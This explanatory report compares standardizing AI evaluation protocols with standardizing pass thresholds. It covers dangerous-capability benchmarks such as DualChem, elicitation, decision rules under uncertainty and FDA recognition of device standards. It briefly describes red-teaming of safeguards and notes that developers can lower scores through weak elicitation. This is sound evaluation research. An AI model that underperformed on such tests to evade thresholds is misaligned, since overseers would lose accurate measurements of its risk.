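# Standardizing how AI systems are tested versus standardizing what they must achieve

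## Standards, AI evaluations and thresholds: the basic terms

A technical standard can specify how to test a product, what result the product must achieve, or both. A test-method standard specifies how to measure and report a property, but not what result is acceptable. A performance-threshold standard sets a level the product must reach or must not exceed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long worked with both kinds for medical devices. Neither kind is settled for advanced AI systems. Companies and government institutes test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a person make a chemical weapon, but they run different tests and do not agree on which results should delay or stop a release.

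### Standards and how they become binding

The usual definition of a standard comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their *ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies* (2019) defines a standard as a document that rests on consensus, has the approval of a recognized body, and provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results" for common and repeated use. Consensus here does not require unanimity, but it does require that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue and that the drafters have tried to reconcile conflicting arguments.

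Developing a standard has five phases. Someone identifies a need, a committee drafts the text, the public comments (normally for at least 60 days), the standards body approves the standard, and the body then publishes and maintains it. Maintenance includes withdrawing a standard that no longer reflects current knowledge.

A standards body is an organization that runs such a process. The revised Circular A-119 (2016), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), lists what US federal agencies should expect of one: openness to interested parties, a balance in which no single interest dominates, due process, an appeals process, and consensus. A document produced this way is a voluntary consensus standard. Agencies also write standards for government use, and industry groups publish guidance under whatever procedure they choose.

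Much of the guidance on AI evaluation comes from agencies and industry groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses an AI evaluation centre, first called the AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence", or "SI", is the new federal term for AI. In January 2026 the centre asked for comments on a draft guide, writing in the announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". A second draft followed in November, with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Both are voluntary guidelines.

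A standard is voluntary until a law or contract cites it. The strongest form of citation is incorporation by reference, in which a regulation names a document and makes its requirements as binding as if the regulator had written them out. A regulator can also give a standard a weaker legal role. The FDA, for example, recognizes some standards and lets manufacturers declare that they conform to them. OMB directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of government-unique ones unless doing so would conflict with the law or be impractical. Agencies that depart from this rule must report their reasons.

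Someone must then show that a product meets the requirements. OMB calls this conformity assessment. It includes laboratory testing, inspection, certification by an outside body, a supplier's own declaration, and accreditation, which checks the competence of the people who do the testing or certifying.

Sometimes a rule is written before there is a standard for how to meet it. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls on developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the code does not specify what this means in practice and proposed three levels of access, from querying a model to full access to its internals. The earlier AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, but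 it also does not describe which kind of access each situation needs.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers mostly test for capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to cyberattacks, and to carrying out AI research without supervision.

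DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI built with CAISSI, is a simple example. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), its makers wanted to know how models handle "dual-use" chemistry, meaning knowledge with both good and harmful applications, and how much a model could help a novice. Its 600 questions, which experts curated and PhD-level evaluators reviewed, cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. A typical question would concern how to synthesize a protein, a process that can produce either a useful material or a harmful one. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them can score well without having the underlying ability.

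To turn questions into measurements, an evaluator embeds each question in a prompt, the full text sent to the model, then collects and grades the answer. The protocol is the full set of choices about tasks, prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and scoring. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) also includes the model's exact version and settings among the things an evaluator must specify. These choices can change scores substantially. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 30% of its attempts. Its expected score on that problem is 30% if the protocol allows one attempt, but about 83% if the protocol allows five independent attempts and requires only one success.

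A model may also do badly because the prompt suits it poorly or because it refuses to answer. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do on a test, for instance by rewording instructions or letting it reason for longer. Too little elicitation produces what Charnock and colleagues call a false negative, where a dangerous capability goes undetected.

Elicitation can also inflate scores if evaluators tune their prompts on the same questions they later report results for. The main precaution is to use separate questions for tuning and reporting. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune on a separate 70–80% of the set, and keep the remaining 20–30%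 unseen until the final run. On a test of DualChem's size, that would mean tuning on 420 to 480 questions and reporting results on 120 to 180. The network offers these shares as a rule of thumb, since a very large test doesn't need as large a share for tuning.

Grading is easy when each question has one right answer. For open-ended answers, evaluators often have a second language model grade them using a written marking scheme, and the network advises checking a sample of the model's marks against human judgement.

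Scale tested roughly 30 models on DualChem. They generally scored about 50%, and the best scored about 67%. If the questions are treated as independent right-or-wrong trials, a score of 67% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way on 600 questions, and between 7 and 8 points on 150. A small gap between two models may therefore be due to sampling error.

The last product is a report. The network advises including the uncertainty along with the score. The evaluator keeps the full logs and a record of the model version, the company serving the model, the prompt templates and the scoring rules, and should also document whether the model's safeguards were on. Without these details, nobody else can repeat the test or tell why a second laboratory got a different score.

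Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, accurate answers to written chemistry questions are evidence of knowledge, but a novice with a correct procedure may still fail to carry it out in the lab, so a high score alone would be weak evidence that a model enables an attack. A test is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. DualChem was some way from saturation in October 2026, when the best score was 67%.

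### Types of evaluation

DualChem is a benchmark, and benchmarks are only one of the instruments in use. Four types recur:

- An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that software grades, which makes it cheap to repeat across many models.
- An agent task gives a model tools, such as a web browser or the means to run code, and measures whether it can complete a longer piece of work on its own.
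- A human uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with some alternative, such as web search.
- A safeguard test measures how well a model's protections hold when testers try to extract harmful help, and often takes the form of "red-teaming", in which the testers play the attacker.

Capability tests and safeguard tests call for different versions of the same model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes a "maximal capability evaluation" in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. This evaluation takes place before the developer adds guardrails and uses every available technique to raise the model's performance. Safeguard evaluations come afterwards, and again whenever the protections change or the model gains a new tool. DualChem touches on both capability and safeguards. FedScoop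 reported that models answered in most scenarios even when they had identified a question as potentially dual-use, which reflects their caution rather than their knowledge of chemistry.

Uplift studies are slower and more expensive than benchmarks but measure something closer to the harm in question. In the Forum's example, a biology trial, one group has an AI model, a control group has only web search, and both attempt specific steps of a protocol for synthesizing a pathogen. The difference in their success indicates the marginal risk, which is the danger the model adds beyond what people could already do.

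The same design works with harmless tasks. In the pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI help, the figure measures Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.6, not the total effect of AI.

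### Capability, safeguard and risk thresholds

None of these numbers is a pass or a fail. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that analysing the DualChem results and making the policy decisions was the government's job. To make such a decision, someone has to set a threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines this as a predefined value above which additional safety measures are deemed necessary. At the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks. They could base these on, among other things, model capabilities, implemented safeguards or estimates of risk.

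A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability that, once reached, triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. A typical one is the ability to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help in creating and deploying a biological weapon. Developers need evidence to decide whether a model fits this description. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common ways of getting it. A developer can show that the new model scores consistently below an older one already judged safe. It can test for a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. Or it can have novices simulate a large part of the attack, with and without the model.

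A safeguard threshold is a required level of performance for the protections around a model. A rule might, for example, require a model to give harmful answers to no more than one in a thousand requests from a fixed set of attacks. A highly capable model could still meet this threshold.

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm in the world. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest thresholds such as a cap on how much a model may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

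They regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds, because they are defined directly in terms of what society wants to limit, but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They recommend using risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds in practice. The drawback is that a capability is only a proxy for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. The same model is more dangerous when more people are trying to misuse it, even though its test scores would be identical.

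### The choice between the test and the result

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' published capability thresholds differ substantially. This makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold or to compare companies' requirements, and the lack of a common minimum could set off a race to the bottom. A shared threshold would address only part of this, because two laboratories with different test protocols could still disagree about whether the same model had crossed it. A shared protocol would make their scores comparable, but each company could still decide which score was too high.

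The choice is harder because AI models change faster than standards do. OMB suggests reviewing the standards cited in federal regulations every three to five years, and NIST's uplift draft has a 90-day comment period. AI developers release new models within months of one another, and outside evaluators have sometimes had less than a week with a model before its release. A 2026 NIST report lists terminology and testing methods and metrics among the areas of AI that urgently need standards. Yet a method that a committee fixes too early may be obsolete by the time a regulator cites it, and a required result may rest on a test that no longer measures anything useful. While evaluations are still maturing and models keep changing, should developers, governments and standards bodies seek agreement on the test, the required result, or both?

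## Fixing the test and fixing the required result

Whether a system meets a requirement depends on how it is measured, what result is required, and how the comparison allows for measurement error. Running a test protocol, *m*, on a system, *a*, such as one version of an AI model, gives a score, *S(a, m)*. To check the requirement, an evaluator compares this score with a threshold, *t*, using a decision rule for handling measurement uncertainty. For a medical device, *t* is often a minimum score. For a dangerous capability, it is usually a trigger for stronger safeguards or a halt.

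A standard may fix *m*, *t*, both or neither. Here are four made-up clauses for a chemistry test like DualChem:

- Protocol only: "Ask the model these 600 questions once each, with this prompt and no tools, and report the percentage of correct answers."
- Threshold only: "A model that scores 60% or more on knowledge of chemical weapons needs stronger safeguards."
- Both: "A model that answers 60% or more of these 600 questions correctly, when asked once each with this prompt and no tools, needs stronger safeguards."
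- Neither: "The developer must assess chemical risks before release and keep a record of the assessment."

Standards bodies already use this distinction. The US-based body ASTM defines a test method as "a definitive procedure that produces a test result". An ASTM specification sets requirements and identifies the test method for each one, so it fixes both *m* and *t*. The FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018) sorts standards by whether they include a test method, acceptance criteria (the stated results that count as passing a given test), both or neither.

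The protocol and the threshold can be in separate documents. ISO/IEC's drafting rules for their own committees (2021) require a separate document for any test method likely to apply to two or more types of product. That document only describes how to run the test, and must not imply that anyone has to run it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide to writing standards that others can check products against, has "separation of types of provisions" as its first principle.

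### Why a numerical threshold needs a protocol

Suppose that model A solves each task in a hacking test in 5% of its attempts, that the attempts are independent, and that a policy requires stronger safeguards at a score of 20%. (These numbers are invented.) If the protocol allows one attempt per task, the model's expected score is 5%, far below the trigger. If the protocol allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them works, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the expected score is about 40%, twice the trigger. The same model's expected score is below the trigger with four attempts (19%) and above it with five (23%). The 20% trigger therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the number of attempts.

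There is also no general formula for converting scores from one protocol to another. Suppose model B solves 8% of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, so it scores 8% whether it gets one attempt per task or ten. B looks more capable than A when both get one attempt, but A scores five times as high as B when both get ten.

Real models show both patterns to some degree. In February 2026 NIST published AI 800-3, a guide to the statistics of benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set is about small tables of data, and the other is about whether logical arguments are valid. The models performed more consistently on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Extra attempts would therefore tend to raise scores more on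 the logic questions, even though the averages are about the same.

The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the threat. An attacker trying to break into a computer can often see whether an attempt has worked and try again with little effort. Someone following a chemical procedure may lose days of work and scarce materials with each failure. Ten attempts may therefore be realistic for hacking but too many for chemistry.

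ISO/IEC's drafting rules forbid requirements that nobody can verify. Committees may not use phrases such as "sufficiently strong", and they may not specify a product's lifetime if no known test can verify it in a reasonably short time. Many AI capability thresholds would break this rule. For example, nobody can verify whether a model gives "significant help" to a novice who wants to build a weapon unless the threshold comes with a way to measure that help.

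A threshold should also cite a particular edition of its test. Under ISO/IEC's rules, a dated reference means only the edition cited, while an undated reference means the latest edition, including any amendments. Suppose a law sets a 20% trigger and cites a hacking test without a date. If the test's next edition allows ten attempts instead of one, the law becomes much stricter for model A even though its text is the same.

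### Thresholds that refer to harm

A risk threshold, such as a limit of one additional attack per decade, refers to events in the world, so it has a meaning before anyone chooses a test protocol. To apply the limit, a developer needs an argument that if *S(a, m)* is below some value, the expected harm is below the limit. The argument has to cover how well test scores predict success in practice, how many people will try, how often the safeguards will stop them, and how much damage each success would do.

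Another invented example shows how these steps can change the verdict. Suppose a developer concludes from its tests that access to a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. If 20 people make an attempt each year, the model adds 0.4 expected successful attacks per decade, which is within the limit, but if 100 people do, it adds two, which exceeds it. Two developers could therefore agree on the limit, the protocol and the score and still reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about the number of attackers.

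### Decision rules

Even when everyone agrees on *m* and *t*, a score close to the threshold can support different verdicts. Suppose a model gets one attempt at each of 100 tasks and solves 15, and the trigger is again 20%. If the tasks are independent draws from a larger pool, the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 100), or about 3.6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 22%. The model's true success rate could therefore be at or above the trigger even though its score is below it.

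Testing laboratories have the same problem with physical measurements. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, describes three common decision rules, which give different results here:

- Simple acceptance compares the score directly with the threshold. Since 15% is less than 20%, the model does not set off the trigger.
- Guarded acceptance clears an item only if its result is inside the limit by a safety margin, called a guard band. If the whole 95% interval must lie below 20%, the model can solve at most 13 tasks, so 15 sets off the trigger.
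- Guarded rejection puts the margin on the other side, so that the limit counts as exceeded only when the evidence is clear. If the whole interval must lie above 20%, the model would have to solve at least 29 tasks to set off the trigger.

Simple acceptance can be wrong up to half the time when a measurement falls very close to the limit. A guard band of two standard errors keeps the probability of accepting an item that is over the limit to at most 2.3%, but it also makes more acceptable items fail. Guarded rejection suits cases where a wrong accusation is the greater worry. In OIML's example, police using a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h.

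The choice of rule therefore depends on which mistake is worse. In the 15-out-of-100 example, the normal approximation gives about an 8% chance that the true success rate is above 20%, assuming no other information about the model. That chance may be too high if the test concerns biological weapons, but acceptable if the possible harm is small and a false alarm would delay a useful product for months.

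An acceptance criterion such as "below 20%" does not settle this. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, explains why simple acceptance criteria alone cannot define a valid decision rule. OIML notes that parties who use simple acceptance usually also require the measurement uncertainty to be small enough for the purpose. A standard for an AI test could do this by setting a minimum number of tasks. With a score of 15%, about 200 tasks would bring the top of the 95% interval down to 20%, and simple and guarded acceptance would then give the same result.

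ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, advises laboratories and their customers to agree on the decision rule before measuring, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one. ILAC also describes verdicts other than pass and fail, such as a "conditional pass" for a result inside the guard band. That verdict would fit the model with 15 successes, and an AI policy could require more testing before releasing a model that receives it.

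ILAC expects the recipient of a verdict to specify the decision rule, since the recipient bears the risk if the verdict is wrong. That reasoning does not apply when an AI developer tests its own model against its own threshold, because the developer chooses the rule but much of the harm from a wrongly cleared model would fall on other people.

The size of the uncertainty depends on what the score estimates. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The interval from 8% to 22% is for generalized accuracy. If the model always solves the same 15 tasks and never the others, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 15%, with no uncertainty, and it would pass even under guarded acceptance. NIST found that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized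 accuracy. Generalized accuracy is usually the better choice for dangerous capabilities, because attackers are not limited to the tasks in the test. A standard that sets a threshold should specify which kind of accuracy the threshold applies to.

### Performance, design and process standards

The distinction between fixing *m* and fixing *t* is easy to confuse with the older distinction between performance standards and design standards. OMB defines a performance standard as one that states the required results "without stating the methods for achieving the required results". A design standard, which OMB calls prescriptive, may specify an item's materials or how to make it. In ISO/IEC's example of a table, a design requirement is that it have four wooden legs, and a performance requirement is that it meet certain criteria for stability and strength.

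International trade rules and US policy both favour performance standards. Article 2.8 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires member countries to base technical regulations on performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics "wherever appropriate". OMB tells US agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible. ISO/IEC reasons that such standards leave the most freedom for technical development. The preference has never been absolute. *Performance VS Design Standards* (Hemenway, 1980), a report for NIST's predecessor, examined why performance standards were not used more often.

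None of this is a reason to fix thresholds instead of tests, because the "methods" in OMB's definition are ways of making a product, not ways of testing it. Performance standards depend heavily on test methods. Anyone can count a table's legs, but to check its strength a laboratory has to know how much weight to put on it, where and for how long. ISO/IEC warn that specifying performance can lead to complicated, costly and lengthy testing. In AI, a design rule might forbid developers to train a model on certain virology papers, and an inspector could check this from the training records. A performance rule might limit how much the model can help a novice grow a virus, and checking that could take a human uplift study.

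Process standards instead cover what an organization does, such as how it manages risks, and OMB's definition of a standard includes such management practices. An AI process standard might require a developer to test every model before release, record the results and name the person who approves the release. It could also require the developer to choose a protocol and a threshold in advance, without specifying either one itself. For most products, ISO/IEC prefer tests on the finished product to requirements about how to manufacture it, but they make exceptions for products such as pressure vessels, whose manufacturing process may need inspection. The case for process standards in AI is similar, since no evaluator can test a finished model in every situation where people might misuse it.

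OMB treats test methods differently from other standards in one respect. It says that methods of measurement or testing that are "primarily empirical in their formulation" ordinarily need less scrutiny from regulators than standards with less objective elements. This makes sense for measuring the strength of steel but is less convincing for AI. With a 20% trigger already in law, a committee that chose five attempts instead of four would reverse the verdict on model A, and its choice would look like a technical detail.

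### Incentives and minimum elicitation

In many device tests, the manufacturer wants a high score. One of OIML's examples is a metal container that must withstand a pressure of at least 490 kilopascals. If a laboratory damages the container before testing it, the container may burst at too low a pressure. The manufacturer has good reason to object to that, so the regulator mainly has to watch for tests that make the product look better than it is.

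An AI developer may gain from a low score on a dangerous-capability test, because a high score can mean expensive safeguards or a delayed release. The developer can get a low score without falsifying anything, by writing poor prompts, withholding tools, allowing few attempts, setting a small computing budget, or testing a version of the model that refuses to answer. The container's manufacturer has no such incentive, because careless testing would hurt it.

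Companies in other industries have this incentive too. A food company, for example, benefits if the test for a contaminant in its product is not very sensitive. Some AI developers instead want a high score, so that they can advertise their models' hacking skills to customers who defend computer systems. But a standard has to work for the developers who want a low score.

Low scores are also weaker evidence than high ones, because a failure may reflect too little elicitation. The quantity that matters for safety is roughly the highest value of *S(a, m)* across all protocols a realistic attacker could use. Apart from sampling error, the score under any one of these protocols can be lower than that maximum but not higher.

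A test method for dangerous capabilities therefore has to set a minimum level of elicitation, and fixing the number of attempts is only part of this. With four attempts per task, model A scores 19% and stays below the 20% trigger. If a better prompt doubled its success rate on each attempt from 5% to 10%, it would score 34% with the same four attempts. The method would also have to set minimum requirements for tools, computing budget and work on prompts, and say what evaluators should do when the model refuses.

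A minimum leaves evaluators free to do more, which is useful because elicitation techniques improve. It also makes scores harder to compare, since one laboratory may do only the minimum while another spends weeks on prompts. A standard could require one score from a fixed protocol, for comparing models, and another from the strongest elicitation the evaluator could manage, for deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold.

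The decision rule also affects developers' incentives. Under guarded rejection, a developer that wants to avoid the trigger benefits from a small test. With 100 tasks, a model has to score 29% to set off the 20% trigger, but with 25 tasks it has to score 40%. Under guarded acceptance, a developer whose model really is below the threshold has a reason to use more tasks, because they make the guard band narrower.

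## How the FDA uses recognized consensus standards

Medical device manufacturers usually run, or pay for, the tests on their own products. They must file a premarket submission before selling many kinds of device in the US, and the FDA must decide how much of the testing behind it to examine. If a suitable standard exists, the FDA can often rely on the manufacturer's signed statement that the device meets it. The amount of evidence that must accompany the statement depends mainly on whether the standard specifies a test method, acceptance criteria, both or neither.

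### Section 514(c)

Congress created the legal basis for this system in 1997, when it added section 514(c) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, now in the U.S. Code under *Performance standards*, directs the FDA to recognize all or part of appropriate standards from national and international standards organizations. Recognition is the FDA's formal decision that manufacturers may meet a legal requirement by declaring conformity to a standard.

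The FDA must accept a declaration of conformity unless it finds that the supporting data do not show conformity or that the standard does not apply to the device. It can ask for the data at any time. The manufacturer must keep the data for two years after the FDA classifies or approves the device, or for the device's expected design life if that is longer. Manufacturers may also meet the same requirement with other data instead of using a recognized standard.

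The FDA's 2018 guidance on consensus standards explains how the agency applies section 514(c). The guidance is not binding, but it is still current. An August 2026 notice, FDA's *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2026), cites it as the description of the programme. One detail is out of date, because the guidance ties record-keeping to the FDA's former quality system regulation. By February 2026 the FDA was revising other guidance to match a newer regulation, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026).

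### Recognizing a standard

Anyone can ask the FDA to recognize a standard. Under a 2016 amendment, the FDA has 60 calendar days to answer in writing, and it must publish its reasons. It can recognize all, part or none of the standard. When it recognizes only part, it lists the clauses it left out.

According to the FDA's *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020), the agency generally will not recognize a standard if its methods are scientifically unacceptable or technically infeasible, or if it conflicts with the law or another recognized standard. It may also refuse a standard that impedes innovation or creates a barrier to trade.

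Each recognition applies to one version of a standard and has its own number, which therefore works like a dated reference. When the FDA recognized the sixth edition of ISO 10993-1, on the biological evaluation of devices, it replaced number 2-258 with number 2-313. The FDA also publishes a supplemental information sheet for each recognition, which typically covers the standard's scope, the parts the FDA recognizes, its reasons for recognizing them and any transition period. For a standard about one type of product, the sheet usually gives examples of devices the standard applies to.

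### Declarations of conformity

A declaration of conformity names the manufacturer, the device and its model number, and each standard with its recognition number. It also lists any options the manufacturer chose within a standard and any limits on the declaration, such as exactly what the manufacturer tested. A responsible person signs it.

The manufacturer can do the testing in-house or hire a laboratory. If it hires one, it should name the laboratory in the declaration. The FDA recommends testing the final finished device, after all manufacturing steps, including packaging and any sterilization. A manufacturer that tests something else should justify any differences that could affect performance.

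A manufacturer can make a declaration of conformity only if it follows the text of a recognized standard exactly. If it adapts the test method or uses a standard the FDA has not recognized, it can still cite the standard under what the FDA calls "general use", but it should explain how it used the standard and include the underlying data. The FDA has found that manufacturers sometimes get this wrong, for instance by citing a version it does not recognize or by overlooking that it recognized only some clauses.

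All testing must be finished before the manufacturer files. The FDA calls a promise to meet a standard later, before the device goes on sale, a promissory statement. It considers these statements inappropriate in many cases because many standards offer several test options and lack well-defined acceptance criteria, so a reviewer may not learn much from a promise to conform. The FDA accepts promissory statements in some limited cases, but never together with a declaration of conformity.

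Falsifying a declaration is illegal, and the FDA applies this rule even to unintentional falsification if the manufacturer used the declaration to obtain clearance or approval. A device that does not meet the declared standard in every respect counts as "adulterated". The U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* section forbids putting an adulterated device into interstate commerce, and its *Penalties* section sets the basic criminal penalty at up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. For most companies, losing the right to sell the device would probably matter far more than the fine.

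### How much evidence the FDA reads

The 2018 guidance has a table of what should accompany a declaration. It distinguishes five cases:

| What the standard contains | Complete test report? | Supplemental documentation? |
|---|---|---|
| Design standard | No | No |
| Test method and acceptance criteria | No | No |
| Test method, but no acceptance criteria | No | Yes: the criteria used and summary results |
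| Acceptance criteria, but no test method | No | Yes |
| Neither a test method nor acceptance criteria | Yes | Yes: the complete test report |

Take a connector that joins two pieces of medical tubing. (The clauses and numbers here are invented.) A standard could deal with its strength in four ways:

- Method and criterion: "Pull the connector apart at 100 millimetres per minute. It must withstand at least 35 newtons." The FDA generally needs only the declaration.
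- Method only: "Pull the connector apart at 100 millimetres per minute and report the force at which it separates." The manufacturer also has to give the minimum force it considered acceptable and a summary of the results.
- Criterion only: "The connector must withstand at least 35 newtons." The manufacturer has to supply supplemental documentation. This would presumably describe how it pulled the connector.
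- Neither: "The manufacturer must ensure that the connector does not come apart in use." The FDA wants the complete test report.

The FDA reads more evidence when a standard specifies less, because a declaration of conformity then establishes less. Under the first clause, a declaration means that the connector withstood at least 35 newtons in a known test, while under the second it means only that someone ran the test. A connector that separated at 2 newtons would conform to the second clause, and so would one that separated at 60, so conformity to a standard that fixes only a test method is not evidence that a product performs well.

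A design standard might specify a connector's diameter. The FDA asks for no further documents for this kind of standard and does not say why, but such a requirement leaves little to interpret.

The exemption shown in the table for standards with both a method and criteria applies only when there is a single set of predefined criteria. If a standard lets the manufacturer choose what to test, which method to use or which criteria to apply, the manufacturer should explain its choices. The FDA can still request the data behind any declaration.

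The table has no column for the decision rule. Suppose a laboratory measures a connector's strength at 35.1 newtons, plus or minus 1 newton. Unless the standard requires a safety margin, the manufacturer could submit the same declaration as for a connector that withstood 60 newtons, and the reviewer would not normally see either figure.

### Three standards from the guidance

ISO 14971 is a process standard for managing the risks of nearly every kind of medical device. GMP Publishing's *FDA approves new ISO Standard 14971:2019 for medical devices* notes that manufacturers assess the risks that remain after their safety measures against defined criteria. Manufacturers set those criteria themselves, so a declaration of conformity to ISO 14971 shows that they followed a process, but not how small the remaining risks are. The FDA considers standards of this type too general to rely on without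 supporting documents, and recommends a summary test report that includes the results. A Federal Register (2023) notice expanded the FDA's list of recognized standards to include guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning.

IEC 60601-1-2 covers electromagnetic compatibility. It sets general requirements and tests for a device's safety and essential performance during electromagnetic disturbances, and for the disturbances the device emits, according to IECEE's *IEC 60601-1-2:2014*. It does not give specific acceptance criteria for every test a device may need. A single criterion would be hard to write because a flickering screen may be tolerable on a pump that keeps delivering the right dose, but not on a monitor that nurses use to check a patient's heart rhythm. The FDA therefore asks for supporting documentation. An earlier FDA draft memo took the same position and required manufacturers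 to include their test data with a declaration, according to The Gray Sheet's *Firms Must Include EMC Test Results and Criteria*.

ISO 80369-3 covers connectors for enteral applications, such as feeding tubes. It is part of a series on small connectors for liquids and gases, meant to prevent people from connecting the wrong tubes, such as a feeding tube to an intravenous line. Because ISO 80369-3 covers only one application, it can include acceptance criteria that would not suit connectors in general. The FDA says manufacturers may be able to declare conformity to standards of this kind without submitting the underlying data.

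Acceptance criteria are harder to standardize than test methods because one general test can serve many types of device, but what counts as a good result often depends on what the device is for. The IEC standards for electrical medical and laboratory equipment include nearly 100 documents with safety requirements for particular devices, such as infusion pumps, infant incubators and laboratory centrifuges, according to FDA's *Basic Safety and Essential Performance of Medical Electrical Equipment* (2024).

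### Accrediting the test laboratories

Even a standard that specifies both the method and the criteria is of little use if the laboratory runs the test badly or invents the data. To address this problem, the FDA runs the Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA), which Congress authorized as a pilot in 2017 and made permanent in 2022.

The FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA)* describes a voluntary scheme for accrediting laboratories that test medical devices. The FDA first approves accreditation bodies, which assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for laboratory competence, and against additional FDA specifications. A laboratory that passes can then apply to the FDA for ASCA accreditation. A manufacturer that uses an accredited laboratory submits a declaration of conformity with a summary test report, and the FDA does not intend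 to ask for more information about how the laboratory did the tests. The scheme covers biocompatibility (whether a device's materials harm the body) and the basic safety of electrical equipment. The FDA limits it to standards that contain acceptance criteria or provide a way to establish them.

In its 2024 draft guidance, the FDA says accredited laboratories should check whether a manufacturer's risk management file meets the electrical standards, but should not judge whether the risks are acceptable.

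The scheme is small but growing. The FDA handles thousands of device submissions a year. In 2025, it received 136 with ASCA test reports, up from 82 in 2024, according to the FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) Annual Report Calendar Year 2025*. By December 2025 there were 102 accredited laboratories, but only four did biocompatibility tests.

Manufacturers have questioned whether the scheme reduces paperwork. In January 2025 the Advanced Medical Technology Association, an industry group, complained that FDA reviewers were still asking for full test reports, according to BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment'*. The FDA counted only one such request in 2025, so the problem may have eased.

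By the end of 2025, the FDA had audited four accredited laboratories. It had withdrawn accreditation from two, and the other two audits were still open. In some cases, the FDA had concerns about the integrity of the data that laboratories had supplied for submissions. Four audits are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the FDA may have chosen laboratories it already had doubts about. Still, all four had passed an assessment of their competence, so the FDA needed to check laboratories' work even after they were accredited.

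### When a standard changes

When a standards body revises a standard, the FDA does not recognize the new version automatically. It reviews the changes and may recognize more or less of the new text than it did of the old. If it accepts the revision, it usually withdraws the old version, often after a transition period in which manufacturers can declare conformity to either. For example, the FDA recognized the 2019 edition of ISO 14971 in late December 2019 and planned to accept declarations of conformity to the 2007 edition until 25 December 2022 (Mezher, 2020, *FDA Recognizes New Version of ISO 14971*).

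The FDA sets the length of a transition by weighing how much delaying an important scientific update would harm public health against how hard the change would be for manufacturers. It can shorten or skip the transition when a revision addresses an urgent health problem. It can also extend a transition, as it did in August 2026 for version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a method of rating software flaws.

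If a revision of a standard appears while the FDA is reviewing a submission, the agency generally continues to use the version it had already recognized. It may ask for more evidence if the revision addresses a new safety or effectiveness issue that bears on its decision.

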